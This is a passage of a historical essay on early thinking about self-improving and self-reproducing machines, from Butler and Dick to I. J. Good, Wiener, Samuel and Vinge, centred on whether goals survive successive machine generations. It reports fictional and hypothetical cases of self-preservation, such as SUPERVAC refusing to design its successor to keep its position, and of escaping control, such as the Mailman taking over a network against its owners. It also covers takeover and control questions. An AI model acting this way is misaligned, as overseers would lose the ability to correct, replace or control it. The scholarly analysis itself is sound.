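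He would have considered a machine that found its own problems a success. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he thought that people should not be afraid of creating automata as highly organised as themselves but very different, and should take satisfaction in having come so far. He also pointed out that building a machine that composes interesting music would require understanding how beings that need music differ from beings that don't. He was asking where desires come from, which is close to the initial-goal question, but he asked as a scientist trying to understand living things, not as an owner worried about what to tell a machine to do.

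His papers contain a plan for a book or long article on cybernetics, which an editor printed alongside his 1961 letter to the admiral and engineer Axel Berg, *Письмо А. И. Бергу* ("Letter to A. I. Berg"). One part lists the ways systems can improve or create new kinds of system, including variation and selection, learning by trial, self-programming, and the creation of "programmed systems of a higher level". The plan has no entry on whether a higher-level system would share the purpose of the system that programmed it.

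Berg, who headed the Soviet Academy's council on cybernetics, wrote in 1962 that machines do not think and never will. Six years later, in the foreword to the collection, he and his colleagues came close to answering the question that Kolmogorov had left open. They wrote that machines replace human labour only because people created them for a specific purpose and put that purpose into their programs. They said this holds even in the "almost fantastic case" of machines that reproduce themselves or make "even more modernized versions". So they considered improved successors and assumed that the purposes of these machines would still come from people. But a purpose that came from people could still be altered as it was passed on, and their claim does not address that possibility.

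Others who discussed the evolution of machines around this time hoped for it. Konrad Zuse, the German computer pioneer, spoke in Berlin in 1957 about a minimal workshop that could copy itself and grow into whole factories, and ended by suggesting that it might lead to an artificial intelligence that invents things better than people do. The British cyberneticist Gordon Pask argued in 1961 that if the evolving machines became one another's environment, the designer would no longer need to build a drive for evolution into the system's rewards. His proposal is attractive because the designer can specify less. As *From Idea to Reality* describes them, neither Zuse's proposal nor Pask's includes anything to keep the machines to a purpose their designers had chosen.

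### Butler, Dick and Lem

Novelists had been writing about the descendants of machines since the nineteenth century. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a chapter on early fiction, describes today's debates about advanced artificial intelligence as continuing a conversation that began more than a hundred years ago. Taylor, who wrote a history of such ideas with Alan Dorin, calls Samuel Butler one of its central figures. Butler, whose writings on the subject culminated in the novel *Erewhon* (1872), asked the control question. According to *The Next Evolution*, he feared that machines would evolve until they displaced people, and thought that people could probably prevent this only by giving up technological development. He also considered a milder outcome in which people become servants whom the machines treat well, at least while they still need people to maintain them and help them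 reproduce.

Butler's machines evolve with human help, but by the 1930s magazine stories had machines that design themselves. *The Next Evolution* finds in these stories the idea of self-reinforcing progress that Good would set out as an argument in 1965. Philip K. Dick used such machines in "Second Variety" (1953), where one side in a war has left automatic underground factories to produce and improve small killing machines. The factories start to design new types that look like people, including a wounded soldier and a small boy with a teddy bear, which get into the bunkers and kill soldiers of both armies. At the end, an officer realises that a bomb he has seen one type use was made only to destroy the other types.

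In Dick's story, machines do design their successors, and the successors go from killing the enemy to killing people in general, and then to preparing to kill one another. Dick does not say why, and his soldiers have no time to find out. The factories may have drifted from their goal, competition between the types may have favoured the ones that fought their rivals, or the original goal may have been badly worded from the beginning. Dick dramatised the question of whether goals are copied faithfully, but did not separate it from the question of whether the initial goal was right.

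Dick's "Autofac" (1955) tells the opposite story, in which a network of automatic factories keeps supplying goods to the survivors of a war, who cannot make it stop. In the ending, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, a nearly destroyed factory shoots out a torrent of metal seeds that grow into miniature factories. The goal passes intact to the descendants, and the survivors' problem is one of control. Dick had apparently finished the story by October 1954, before Kemeny's article or Moore's.

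Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, which appeared in parts between 1973 and 1981, is about a line of increasingly intelligent computers that the American military commissions for strategic planning. The fourteenth has no interest in military supremacy and lectures on human evolution and reason instead. Its interests change as its intelligence grows, rather than through a copying error or selection among rival machines. The Pentagon gets the more capable machine it ordered and finds out only afterwards what the machine will and won't work on. Lem's story therefore comes closest of all these to the checking question, although humans were the ones who needed to check.

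Many more such stories followed, and Freitas and Merkle list fiction about self-replicating robots from every decade from the 1950s to the 2000s. But a story can make readers worry about changing goals without giving researchers anything to calculate, and Dick's factories had no design that anyone could check for the fault.

### NASA's lunar factory

In 1980 NASA carried out a study of machines that could reproduce themselves on other worlds, including a factory that would grow on the Moon. Its leader, Richard Laing, had worked in the 1970s on automata that reproduce by inspecting their own bodies, the method von Neumann had rejected for fear of paradoxes. Laing showed in a simple model that the method could work and that such automata could pass on changes acquired during their lives. Unlike von Neumann's automaton, such a machine also passes on any damage to its body, unless something specifies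 which changes to leave out. *The Next Evolution* notes that several authors have doubted whether this kind of reproduction would be reliable.

*More Recent Developments*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, quotes the NASA team's fear that the technology might escape control and threaten humanity. The team also thought that a machine able to survive and reproduce in a largely unstructured environment probably had to be capable of "a certain amount of automatic or self-reprogramming". This makes Moore's advice much harder to follow, because he could treat change as an accident that a careful designer might prevent. If a lunar factory has to rewrite its own programs whenever the ground or the machinery behaves unexpectedly, a factory that cannot change will probably fail, so the designers would need to let some parts change and hold others fixed. The team thus raised the control question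 about changes the machine makes itself as well as copying errors.

NASA did not pursue the project, but one participant, Robert Freitas, returned to the subject with Ralph Merkle in their 2004 book. They argued that engineers could design manufacturing machines that cannot evolve, for example by keeping people in charge of the control system or the supply of raw materials, and that the law should forbid self-replicating machines that are not inherently safe. In 2000 the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank, had issued guidelines recommending against designs that could withstand mutation or undergo evolution.

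Moore's half-sentence had become a rule, and this is the clearest case here of a worry that led to further work. But that work focused on preventing change. A machine that cannot change needs no method for keeping its goal while it improves, so anyone who follows the rule never reaches the choosing or checking questions. Taylor and Dorin, in *The Next Evolution*, say they know of no serious scientific investigation of machines that deliberately design better versions of themselves. That overlooks research on self-improving programs, but it fairly reflects how people who studied self-reproduction saw the subject.

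### Probes that cross the galaxy

Self-reproducing spacecraft would have to preserve their goals for longer than any factory would. In 1974 the computer scientist Michael Arbib suggested that a civilisation might send out machines that copy themselves each time they have travelled a fixed distance, so that they keep a constant density as they spread outward in a sphere. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any species that engages in interstellar communication would eventually build a self-reproducing universal constructor and use it to explore and colonise the galaxy. Because no such machines have arrived here, he concluded that no other such species exists.

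Tipler's argument depends on the probes continuing to do their job. He wrote that once a probe reaches another solar system, all the system's resources become available to the species "that controls" the machine. For this to hold after thousands of generations, each probe must still be working for a species that its ancestors left thousands of years earlier.

Carl Sagan and William Newman attacked the argument in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983). They replied that machines multiplying without limit would consume much of the matter in the galaxy, so a prudent civilisation would not build them and would try to destroy any it found. A defender of the probes could answer this control problem as Moore did, by limiting their reproduction. But a probe could lose that instruction like any other, and it would then have more descendants than a probe that kept it.

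Whether probes would lose their original goal through copying errors depends on the number of copies and the care taken over each. If probes move in steps of ten light years across a galaxy 100,000 light years wide, the longest lines of descent have about 10,000 generations. If the description has ten billion symbols and the copier gets one symbol in a trillion wrong, 1% of copies contain an error, and a probe at the far side inherits about 100 errors. If each probe instead carries three copies of its description and uses von Neumann's majority rule, the error rate falls to about three in 10<sup>24</sup> per symbol. Even if a hundred billion probes are built, one for every star, the chance of even one altered description is then about 0.3%.

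Error correction could deal with random copying errors, needing only some extra memory and a reliable way of comparing the copies, but it would not prevent changes that the probes accept on purpose. Tipler said that his machines could never become obsolete because their makers could instruct them by radio to build the latest devices. A probe that accepts such instructions can also receive a mistaken or hostile one and copy it faithfully from then on. If it also has to reprogram itself to cope with unfamiliar planets, as the NASA team expected, it needs some way to tell an improvement from a change of purpose. The people who took up these ideas went on calculating how fast the probes could spread. As late as 2015 the physicist S. Jay Olson worked out how an advanced civilisation might expand from one galaxy to others, using probes much like Arbib's, which copy themselves at fixed intervals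 and keep a constant density.

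## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, 1959–1965

Each of I. J. Good's machines designs a better machine instead of copying itself, so random copying errors matter less than what the machine chooses to build and whether it can tell what it has built. Good published the idea briefly in 1959 and at more length in 1965, and returned to it several times before his death in 2009.

organism.earth's *Irving John Good* gives his original name as Isadore Jacob Gudak and his year of birth as 1916. The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, describes a watchmaker's son from London who studied mathematics at Cambridge and played chess well enough for the British champion, Hugh Alexander, to recruit him as a codebreaker. At Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, Good was Alan Turing's chief statistician for much of the war, and the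 two men talked about intelligent machines and an automatic chess player. Good later worked on early computers at Manchester and for the Royal Naval Scientific Service, and moved to Virginia Tech in 1967. He was a lifelong Bayesian, meaning that he assigned a probability to every claim and revised it as evidence came in.

### Learning with a fixed aim

Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) began as a lecture at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, in December 1958, and IBM issued the text the following June. Most of it is about the perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed to learn to tell shapes apart. A grid of sensory points, each on or off, feeds a layer of units through random connections, some of which excite the units and some of which inhibit them. In the simplest version, a unit with *x* active exciting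 connections and *y* active inhibiting ones puts out (*x* − *y*)*v*, where *v* is the unit's current "value". The experimenter shows the machine a square or a circle and reinforces the response they consider right, which raises *v* in the units that contributed to it.

The aim of telling squares from circles is the experimenter's. The perceptron doesn't represent it, except in the values that training leaves behind. Good's own definition of learning, by contrast, starts from "an organization with an aim" and a procedure for trying to achieve it. The organisation learns if experience leads it to change the procedure and the changes tend to be improvements. The method for changing the procedure is itself a procedure, and Good called this second procedure type II. It can also improve with experience, and so on for higher types. He conjectured that successive layers of the brain's cortex correspond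 to higher and higher types.

A chess program might have an ordinary procedure that picks moves and a type II procedure that changes how it picks them, for instance by marking down a kind of position after losing from it. If the program detects that it overreacts to single losses, it might revise the type II procedure to wait until it has played 20 games before changing anything. Revising the type II procedure in this way is type II learning, and the program's aim throughout is still to win.

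The aim has to stay the same because, at every level, it is the standard for judging whether a change is an improvement. Good was thus already making the distinction that Everitt and colleagues drew in 2016 between an agent's policy and its utility function. He applied it to procedures that improve procedures, which is close to the modern meaning of recursive self-improvement. The distinction probably came easily to him as a Bayesian, since in Bayesian theory evidence changes probabilities but not utilities. But a definition cannot prevent a machine's aim from changing. If a high-level procedure altered the aim by mistake, the machine would no longer be learning in Good's sense, but it would keep running.

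Good also wanted the machine to improve without an experimenter. If it could detect that it had found a better way to classify its experiences, it could "reward" itself by reinforcing the procedures that had succeeded. He therefore asked how a machine could recognise such an improvement. When the stimuli are points that fall into clusters, a formula can measure how well the clusters separate. A criterion for more general cases was hard to find. He thought the machine would need some measure of simplicity, even a poor one, and a tendency to reinforce the circuits for simple hypotheses.

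This resembles the checking question, except that Good asked it about the machine's understanding and not about its aim. His answer also gives the machine a second thing to pursue. He compared self-reward to the pleasure a child takes in understanding things, in addition to its more obvious instinctive needs, and he suggested that the importance a machine attaches to understanding could be a design parameter. If that parameter were set too high, the machine might keep tidying its concepts and neglect its job. Good did not discuss whether a preference for simplicity might override the machine's aim, as learned goals did in George Price's story.

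Good gave some thought to making machines alike. He favoured random wiring because a large random network offers more variety for its cost and lets the designer avoid some problems. Two truly random networks would start out different, but Good pointed out that pseudo-random numbers, which look random but can be reproduced by starting the procedure from the same point, would ensure that every automaton began in the same state. Machines with identical wiring would still soon differ if they had different experiences.

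To explain how a brain survives the loss of neurons, Good cited von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts, and a paper on the same problem by Edward Moore and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In the year that paper appeared, Moore also warned against letting his artificial plants evolve. Good didn't share Moore's worry about selection. He wrote that natural evolution is wasteful and blind, but that people can control artificial selection intelligently.

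### The aim of serving human beings

Good discusses machines that design machines only on the last of the lecture's 17 pages. Just before that, he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, give or take a factor of one and a half, if anyone managed it within a century. That would be between about 1972 and 1988, counting from the lecture.

Good wrote that once such a machine was good enough, perhaps at a cost of $100,000,000, people could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He added that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

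Barrat dates the idea of an intelligence explosion to talks that Good gave in 1962, but this paragraph already contains the argument, its danger and a 14-word answer to the initial-goal question.

A lot depends on what "them" refers to. In the preceding sentences, "the machines" are all those the explosion produces, and nearly all of them were designed by other machines. People can give the first machine an aim. For the others to share it, either each machine must pass it on, or people must keep setting the aims of machines they didn't design and may not understand. The second option seems unlikely, because Good has just left every problem of technology to the machines. The first option is goal preservation, and he would have been assuming it without saying so. But it may be a mistake to read a theory into one sentence at the end of a lecture about something else. Perhaps he didn't distinguish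 the first machine from the rest.

He did not explain how to give a machine this aim either. He expected efficient artificial intelligence to use a general-purpose computer for the parts of thinking that people had completely analysed, and partly random networks for the rest. Nobody had analysed "serving human beings" well enough to program it, so a network would have to learn it from reinforcement, and someone would have to decide, case by case, which of its actions had served people. Price's inventor had met the same difficulty with benevolence.

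In the final paragraph, Good said he thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", an idea that recalls von Neumann's minimum number of parts. If so, there would be very little time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He saw that such a sudden change would be dangerous, so he recommended more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He did not suggest that they use the extra time to find out what the later machines would aim at.

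### The explosion argument, premise by premise

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) developed from talks Good gave in October 1962, at a conference in Los Angeles, and in January 1963. He finished a first draft of the paper that April and amended it slightly in May 1964, according to his note in the paper, which is reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*.

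The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Barrat connects this with the nuclear arms race and other dangers of the time, which he thinks Good believed only better thinking could overcome. The word "early" is important for what follows, because if delay is dangerous, then anything that might delay the machines' construction is a problem to solve.

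Good's argument for the explosion takes three sentences:

1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. The design of machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
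5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step (3) does not quite follow. Good's machine is a better designer than any one person, but not necessarily better than the many people who will have spent years building it. A defender can reply that the machine "far" surpasses any individual, and that its owner could run several at once.

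Step (4) needs a further premise, that the improvements do not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 50% better, which designs one that is 25% better, and so on, with the gain halving each time. No machine will ever be more than about 2.4 times as good as the first. If each machine instead designs one that is 50% better, the tenth successor is about 58 times as good as the first. Good gave no reason in these sentences to expect one pattern over the other. His conclusion about people is safer than his claim of an "explosion", since even the first machine is by definition far ahead of them.

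Good's argument has two other gaps that bear directly on goals. The first is that its premises show only that the machine could design a better one, not that it would. An explosion requires the machine to do so, either because somebody tells it to and it obeys, or because doing so serves its own goal. In the 1959 version, people put the machine to work. In 1965, Good at first left open why the machine would do it, and then discussed a machine that refuses.

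The second gap is that Good's definition covers only intellectual activities, so a successor that surpasses its maker in all of them counts as "better" whatever its goals. If a chess program with broad abilities designed a successor superior to itself at chess, mathematics and machine design, the successor would be a better machine by Good's standard even if it aimed for draws rather than wins. Von Neumann's concept of "complication" also left out goals.

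This does not affect the argument through step (4), since an explosion can occur even if the machines' goals change. It matters in step (5) because people will need no more inventions only if machines keep inventing what people need, and after the first round the successors do the inventing. If each successor has, say, a 95% chance of keeping its maker's aim, the tenth has about a 60% chance of still having the original aim. The conclusion about the last invention therefore depends on goal preservation, which none of the premises mentions.

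The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good thought this showed that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine with ordinary abilities would be a waste of money, but said that for double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent.

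All this takes up a few pages near the beginning of a 58-page paper. Most of the rest is about how a brain might work, especially Good's "subassembly" theory. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a concept corresponds to the activity of a large group of neurons that excite one another, and Good modified this by adding smaller groups within the large ones. According to Barrat, Good told an interviewer in 1996 that reading about artificial neural networks had moved him to write the paper.

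### Docile enough

Barrat points out that people who quote the argument usually leave out the proviso about docility. For example, organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the sentence at "the last invention that man need ever make." The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge kept the proviso when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Good himself left it out later in the paper, when he wrote that it was more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century and that it would be the last invention man need make.

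The proviso is about control. In 1959 Good had wanted the machines to have the right aim. Here he wanted the first machine to be docile enough to explain how people can control it. As Barrat says, this implies that people may not know how themselves.

The proviso may require only a small amount of docility, which people could use to get more. A machine trained to answer questions truthfully might still resist being switched off, and its owners could learn from its answers how to build a switch that it cannot block. If docility does not come in degrees, the arrangement is circular, because people can trust the machine's advice about restraining it only if they already have a good deal of control over it.

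Even so, the proviso concerns only the first machine. The second will be more capable, and a method that restrains the first may not restrain the second. Perhaps Good thought that people in control of the first machine could order it to build only docile successors. That is a sensible plan, but it assumes the first machine can check a mind better than its own, which is the checking question. Or he may have imagined each machine advising people about itself, so that the proviso would have to hold in every generation. His sentence is too short to show which he had in mind.

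Good did consider later machines in the paper's abstract. He believed the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that his subassembly theory would partly explain its behaviour. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, he wrote, and "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

The "principles" are design principles. Good had just described how the first machine would work, and he declined to do the same for its successors. This was reasonable modesty, and it does not commit him to any view of what their goals would be. It is possible to know a machine's goal without knowing how it will pursue it. The owner of a superb chess program cannot predict its moves, but can predict that it will win, as long as winning is still its goal. Someone who refuses to guess how later machines will work could still ask whether they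 will serve human beings, and might think the question more pressing because their methods will be obscure. Good went straight on to remark, about the first machine, that man would probably construct the deus ex machina in his own image.

### The machine that would not design its replacement

Good came closest to asking whether goals would be preserved when he responded to a story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He did not regard this as a serious difficulty, since the machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition".

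Good did not name the story, but it may have been Jackson Granholm's "Day of Reckoning", printed in the magazine Computers and Automation in July 1956, fifteen months before Price's. In the bookseller Ptak's (2011) summary, the operators of SUPERVAC, a reliable and indispensable computer, give it the order "Describe the detailed design of your superior successor!" SUPERVAC behaves erratically, works on the problem for about twelve hours, and then reports that it has an excellent position and does not wish to give it up at this time. The match is a conjecture, but Good could easily have seen the story, since he had an article coming out in the same magazine in 1959.

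Either way, the machine in the story faces the choosing question, and its answer depends on its goal. Suppose, with invented figures, that SUPERVAC solves 100 problems a year and its successor would solve 1,000. If its goal is that problems get solved, it should design the successor at once and accept being scrapped. But it should refuse if its goal is to solve problems itself, because the successor would leave it none to solve. Before it was ordered to design a successor, it would have behaved the same way with either goal.

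In Good's summary, SUPERVAC refuses because it worries about its position. It does not give the reason that later theorists found most interesting, which is to protect its goal. A machine that cares only about getting problems solved might still refuse if it expected its successor to use its abilities for something else.

Good's reply works well for a machine that wants to keep its job, because the machine can improve itself without a separate successor taking over. But the machine has to regard the improved version as itself. If it expects to become a thousand times more capable, with different circuits and different ways of thinking, it may well wonder in what sense it will still be the one doing the job.

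The phrase "out of all recognition" raises the question of whether the machine's aim would change too, but Good did not say. He may have meant that only its equipment and abilities would change, with the aim fixed as in his definition of learning. But gradual change does not guarantee a fixed aim. Suppose the chess program values a draw at 0.4 of a win, and every upgrade makes it stronger but also raises that value by 0.01. The first upgrade is an improvement even by the program's original standard, since it gains many wins and gives up very few of them for draws. The upgraded program then evaluates the next upgrade by its own slightly different standard, and accepts it too. After 50 upgrades, it values a draw at 0.9 of a win and will accept a draw in nearly every game.

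A machine that accepted fifty small upgrades in turn might have refused the fiftieth version if it had been offered at the start. A machine that looked far enough ahead would foresee the result and refuse the first upgrade, or insist on upgrades that left its scoring unchanged. Whether gradual improvement preserves the goal depends on how far ahead the machine looks and whether it can distinguish changes to its scoring from other changes. A single large redesign would at least let it inspect the whole change at once. Good recommended gradual improvement because it would get around the machine's objection, but small steps would also give the machine less reason to object to each change in its goal.

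Good raised the refusal as a possible obstacle to the explosion, showed that the explosion could go ahead anyway, and moved on. Given his opening claim about survival, it was natural for him to ask whether the refusal would stop the explosion. But the story also implies that if a machine can refuse to design a successor for its own reasons, it can agree for its own reasons too, and will then presumably design the successor to suit them.

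### What Good wrote afterwards

Between the two main texts, Good edited *The Scientist Speculates* (1962) and wrote a chapter for it on the social implications of artificial intelligence. In the passage that Barrat quotes, intelligent machines make useful political and economic suggestions, and need to do so to compensate for the problems their own existence creates. These problems include overpopulation, because disease will have disappeared, and unemployment, because of efficient "low-grade robots that the main machines had designed". Good is describing machines that design other machines, and he expects the designed ones to put people out of work by doing their jobs too well. He doesn't consider in this passage that they might do something other than the jobs they were designed for.

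Good's *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) gives more attention to the dangers. According to its abstract, he sorted computers into thirteen generations, the last five still to come. The abstract also says he repeated that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive within a few decades, and emphasised both its promise and its dangers. He suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers, and hoped that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards. The paper also discusses pulling out the plug, which addresses the question of control. In 1972, ten men from machine-intelligence research and related industries met at a villa on Lake Como to discuss threats to humanity from such machines, but no lasting association of the kind Good wanted appeared before the 1990s.

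In "Ethical Machines" (1982), Good finally suggested how to give a machine the kind of aim he had called for in 1959. People would supply it with many examples of behaviour that others considered ethical, and of discussions about ethics. From these the machine would formulate one or more consistent general theories, detailed enough to work out the probable consequences in most realistic situations. This was an advance on one sentence about serving human beings, because the programmer would not have to define ethics. It also anticipated training systems on human judgments.

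The plan describes a single machine. A successor raises a new difficulty, because Good allowed that the examples might support more than one theory. Suppose they fit both "never lie" and "lie only to prevent serious harm". If the machine passes on its theory, the successor inherits any mistake in it. If it passes on only the examples, the successor may adopt the other theory, and the two machines will disagree the first time a lie would prevent serious harm. Good offered his proposal as an answer to what the first machine should learn, but it also makes it possible to ask precisely what a successor should inherit.

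These writings were a small part of Good's output. His *Subject Index of the Good Thinking Bibliography* (2003) covers items numbered as high as 1457, mostly on probability and statistics. It lists three under the social implications of artificial intelligence, apparently the texts of 1962, 1970 and 1982. The 1959 lecture and the 1965 paper are listed instead under such subjects as cell assemblies and the thickness of the cortex.

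In 1998 Good received a computer pioneer award from the IEEE Computer Society and wrote a short autobiography in the third person, which nobody read out at the ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and friend for thirty years, later gave a copy to Barrat, who quotes it. Good recalled that his 1965 paper opened with a sentence about the survival of man, and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings".

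Barrat calls this a U-turn. Good's expectations had certainly changed, but he had already named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959 and in 1970 had called for an association to deal with the dangers. His reason was new. He compared people to lemmings because he thought their countries would race one another to build the machines even if all of them could see the danger. That danger would remain even if every machine passed on its aim perfectly.

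## Turing, Wiener, Minsky and Vinge on purpose and control, 1951–1993

Good had discussed intelligent machines with Turing during the war. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing proposed educating a machine much as people educate a child. The teacher would press one key for pleasure and another for pain, and the machine would come to treat other things as desirable because they had often gone with pleasure. Turing concluded that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

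Like the machines in Price's story, Turing's machine acquires new wants as it learns, but he did not ask whether the wants its teacher gave it would last. He considered control instead in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC talk from May 1951. He said people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but would still feel greatly humbled as a species.

A year later Warren McCulloch, who had taken part in the Pasadena discussion of von Neumann's lecture, described the self-reproducing automaton as a machine that can also learn. It could therefore make other machines "better adapted to its environment", or machines that change as the environment does. This comes close to Good's intelligence explosion. But a successor can be better adapted to its environment and worse at its job. If the people around a chess machine stopped playing chess, its best-adapted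 successor would do something else, and by McCulloch's standard that would be an improvement.

### Wiener and the purpose put into the machine

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, explained why a power switch might not be enough. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he used the example of programs that learn to play checkers. Such a program scores each possible move by a weighted sum of features, like the pieces it would gain or lose and its room to move. It periodically stops playing to review past games and calculate which weights would have corresponded best to winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

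Machines also work faster than people, so a person may need longer to understand a machine's plan than the machine needs to carry it out. Someone with a hand on the switch may therefore not know when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the patient's muscles may be sound but he cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

If people cannot interrupt the machine in time, its goal has to be right before it starts. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine built to fight a nuclear war would have to learn from war games, because nobody would survive enough real wars to train it. If the rules for winning the game differ from the country's aims, the machine may win on points and destroy the country. Wiener wrote that people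 had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

This is the initial-goal question, and Wiener reached it through the control question. If the factory's owner could always step in early, a badly worded goal would leave him with only a few thousand unwanted bottles. Wiener also doubted that control would get easier. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

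Wiener came close to discussing self-improving machines. He sorted game-playing programs by level, from those with a rigid policy to those whose policy improves with learning, and saw no foreseeable limit to the levels that machines might reach. He thought the brain was still ahead because of its "capacity to modify itself into a new machine". A machine that acquired this capacity would have successors in the sense used here. But Wiener worried about the moment when people give a machine its purpose, and did not ask whether that purpose would remain after the machine had modified itself.

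Near the end of the article, Wiener did ask whether a purpose survives a process that outlasts the people who serve it, but he asked this about science. He wrote that a scientist may believe research serves the human ends he cares about, but has to keep re-examining that belief because science develops so slowly that he sees only a small part of it. The same advice would apply to the owner of a long line of machines.

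### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* gives his core argument that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He held that, apart from an occasional malfunction, only what people put into a machine comes out of it. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

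Wiener had already rejected the saying that nothing comes out of a machine except what went in, but he and Samuel agreed on more than it appears. Wiener's bottle factory has no will of its own and ruins its owner by doing exactly what its programmer told it to do. A machine's intentions can therefore come entirely from its programmer and still surprise him. Samuel was arguing about where those intentions come from, and Wiener about whether anyone can foresee them in time.

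Samuel's account of derived intentions also applies to successors, but it is less reassuring there. Suppose a programmer tells a chess program to become as strong as possible. The program derives the aim of building a successor with a higher rating. The successor derives the aim of raising its rating by any legal means, and builds a third program that plays only weak opponents. Samuel could trace every step back to the original instruction, but the third program avoids the strong opponents that the programmer wanted it to beat. His argument shows that the last goal is derived from the first, but not that the two are the same.

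He also set malfunctions aside as infrequent, which is reasonable for one machine that someone can repair, but less so for successive generations of von Neumann's self-reproducing automata.

Samuel still held his view in 1981. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a calmer paper from 1952, in which Wiener had denied that machines threaten people through any independent will and located the danger in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". This is very close to what Samuel argued in 1960. Samuel attributed Wiener's early complacency partly to a belief that computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain. He wrote that Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that events had shown these fears to be largely unjustified. Samuel's own field had probably helped to change Wiener's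 mind, since Wiener's 1960 article relies heavily on machines that learn checkers, but Samuel did not mention this.

### Wiener on machines that reproduce

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book finished in August 1963, Wiener returned to the relation between a maker and what he makes, this time through theology. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, the Devil plays a game against God for human souls. God created the Devil and seems to have given him all his powers, but the contest is real only if God can lose. Wiener thought an inventor who plays against his own learning machine is in a similar position. This answers Samuel, whether or not Wiener had him in mind, because a machine can get all its intentions from its programmer and still work against the programmer.

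Wiener's book covers machines that learn, machines that reproduce themselves, and the coordination of machines with people. In his outline, he placed the moral traps under the last of these. He introduced reproduction as a technical matter, saying he would show that machines can make other machines "in their own image". The outline therefore treats a machine's purpose separately from its reproduction.

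Wiener stated two premises that together raise the question of whether a machine's purpose survives copying, but he went on to discuss games without connecting them. He called natural selection a kind of learning by the race, and on the next page he defined a learning system as one that adjusts its method to improve by some criterion of merit, which in checkers is winning. If selection is a kind of learning, it must also have a criterion, and that can only be leaving descendants. A line of reproducing machines would then keep learning by a standard that nobody gave it, and it would "learn" to drop the designer's purpose if that purpose reduced the number of descendants. Moore had warned of roughly this in 1956.

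He had also paired the two subjects in "On Learning and Self-Reproducing Machines", a chapter he added to his book *Cybernetics* in 1961. His method of reproduction there copies a device's behavior but not its internal structure. The copying apparatus feeds the same random electrical noise to the original and to an adjustable device, which it tunes until the two respond alike. The copy inherits a goal only to the extent that the goal affects the original's responses to the noise. The original and the copy could behave alike in every test and still have different goals, like Rajcic and Søgaard's two tennis players.

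### The Mailman and Minsky's afterword

By the 1980s the idea of self-improving machines had attracted new writers, including Vinge. His novella *True Names*, written in 1979 and 1980, centres on a self-improving program called the Mailman, which is quietly taking over a worldwide computer network. The heroes assume that the Mailman is a person, or perhaps an alien.

An old programmer code-named Erythrina works out where the Mailman came from. About ten years earlier, a team at the National Security Agency had written a small program to protect computer systems. They designed it to live inside a large system and slowly grow in power and awareness, regardless of the operators' policies or mistakes. The managers cancelled the project, but somebody left a copy running. It grew into the Mailman, which was "only doing what he had been designed to do", protecting the system from everyone, including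 its owners.

The Mailman's goal therefore survives a huge increase in ability, unchanged by copying errors or selection. The disaster comes from the goal the agency chose and from the lack of any way to interrupt the program. In the story, Vinge addresses the initial-goal and control questions and takes for granted that the goal will last.

Marvin Minsky, the head of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote an afterword for the 1984 edition. In 1966 he had predicted that programs able to improve themselves would start a rapid evolutionary process. In the afterword he discussed the dangers, beginning with those of telling a computer what to achieve and leaving it to find the means. One danger is that people don't know what they want, because nobody has a single, pure set of wishes waiting to be clearly expressed. Another is that the machine misinterprets the request, as in the tale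 of the monkey's paw, which Wiener had also used.

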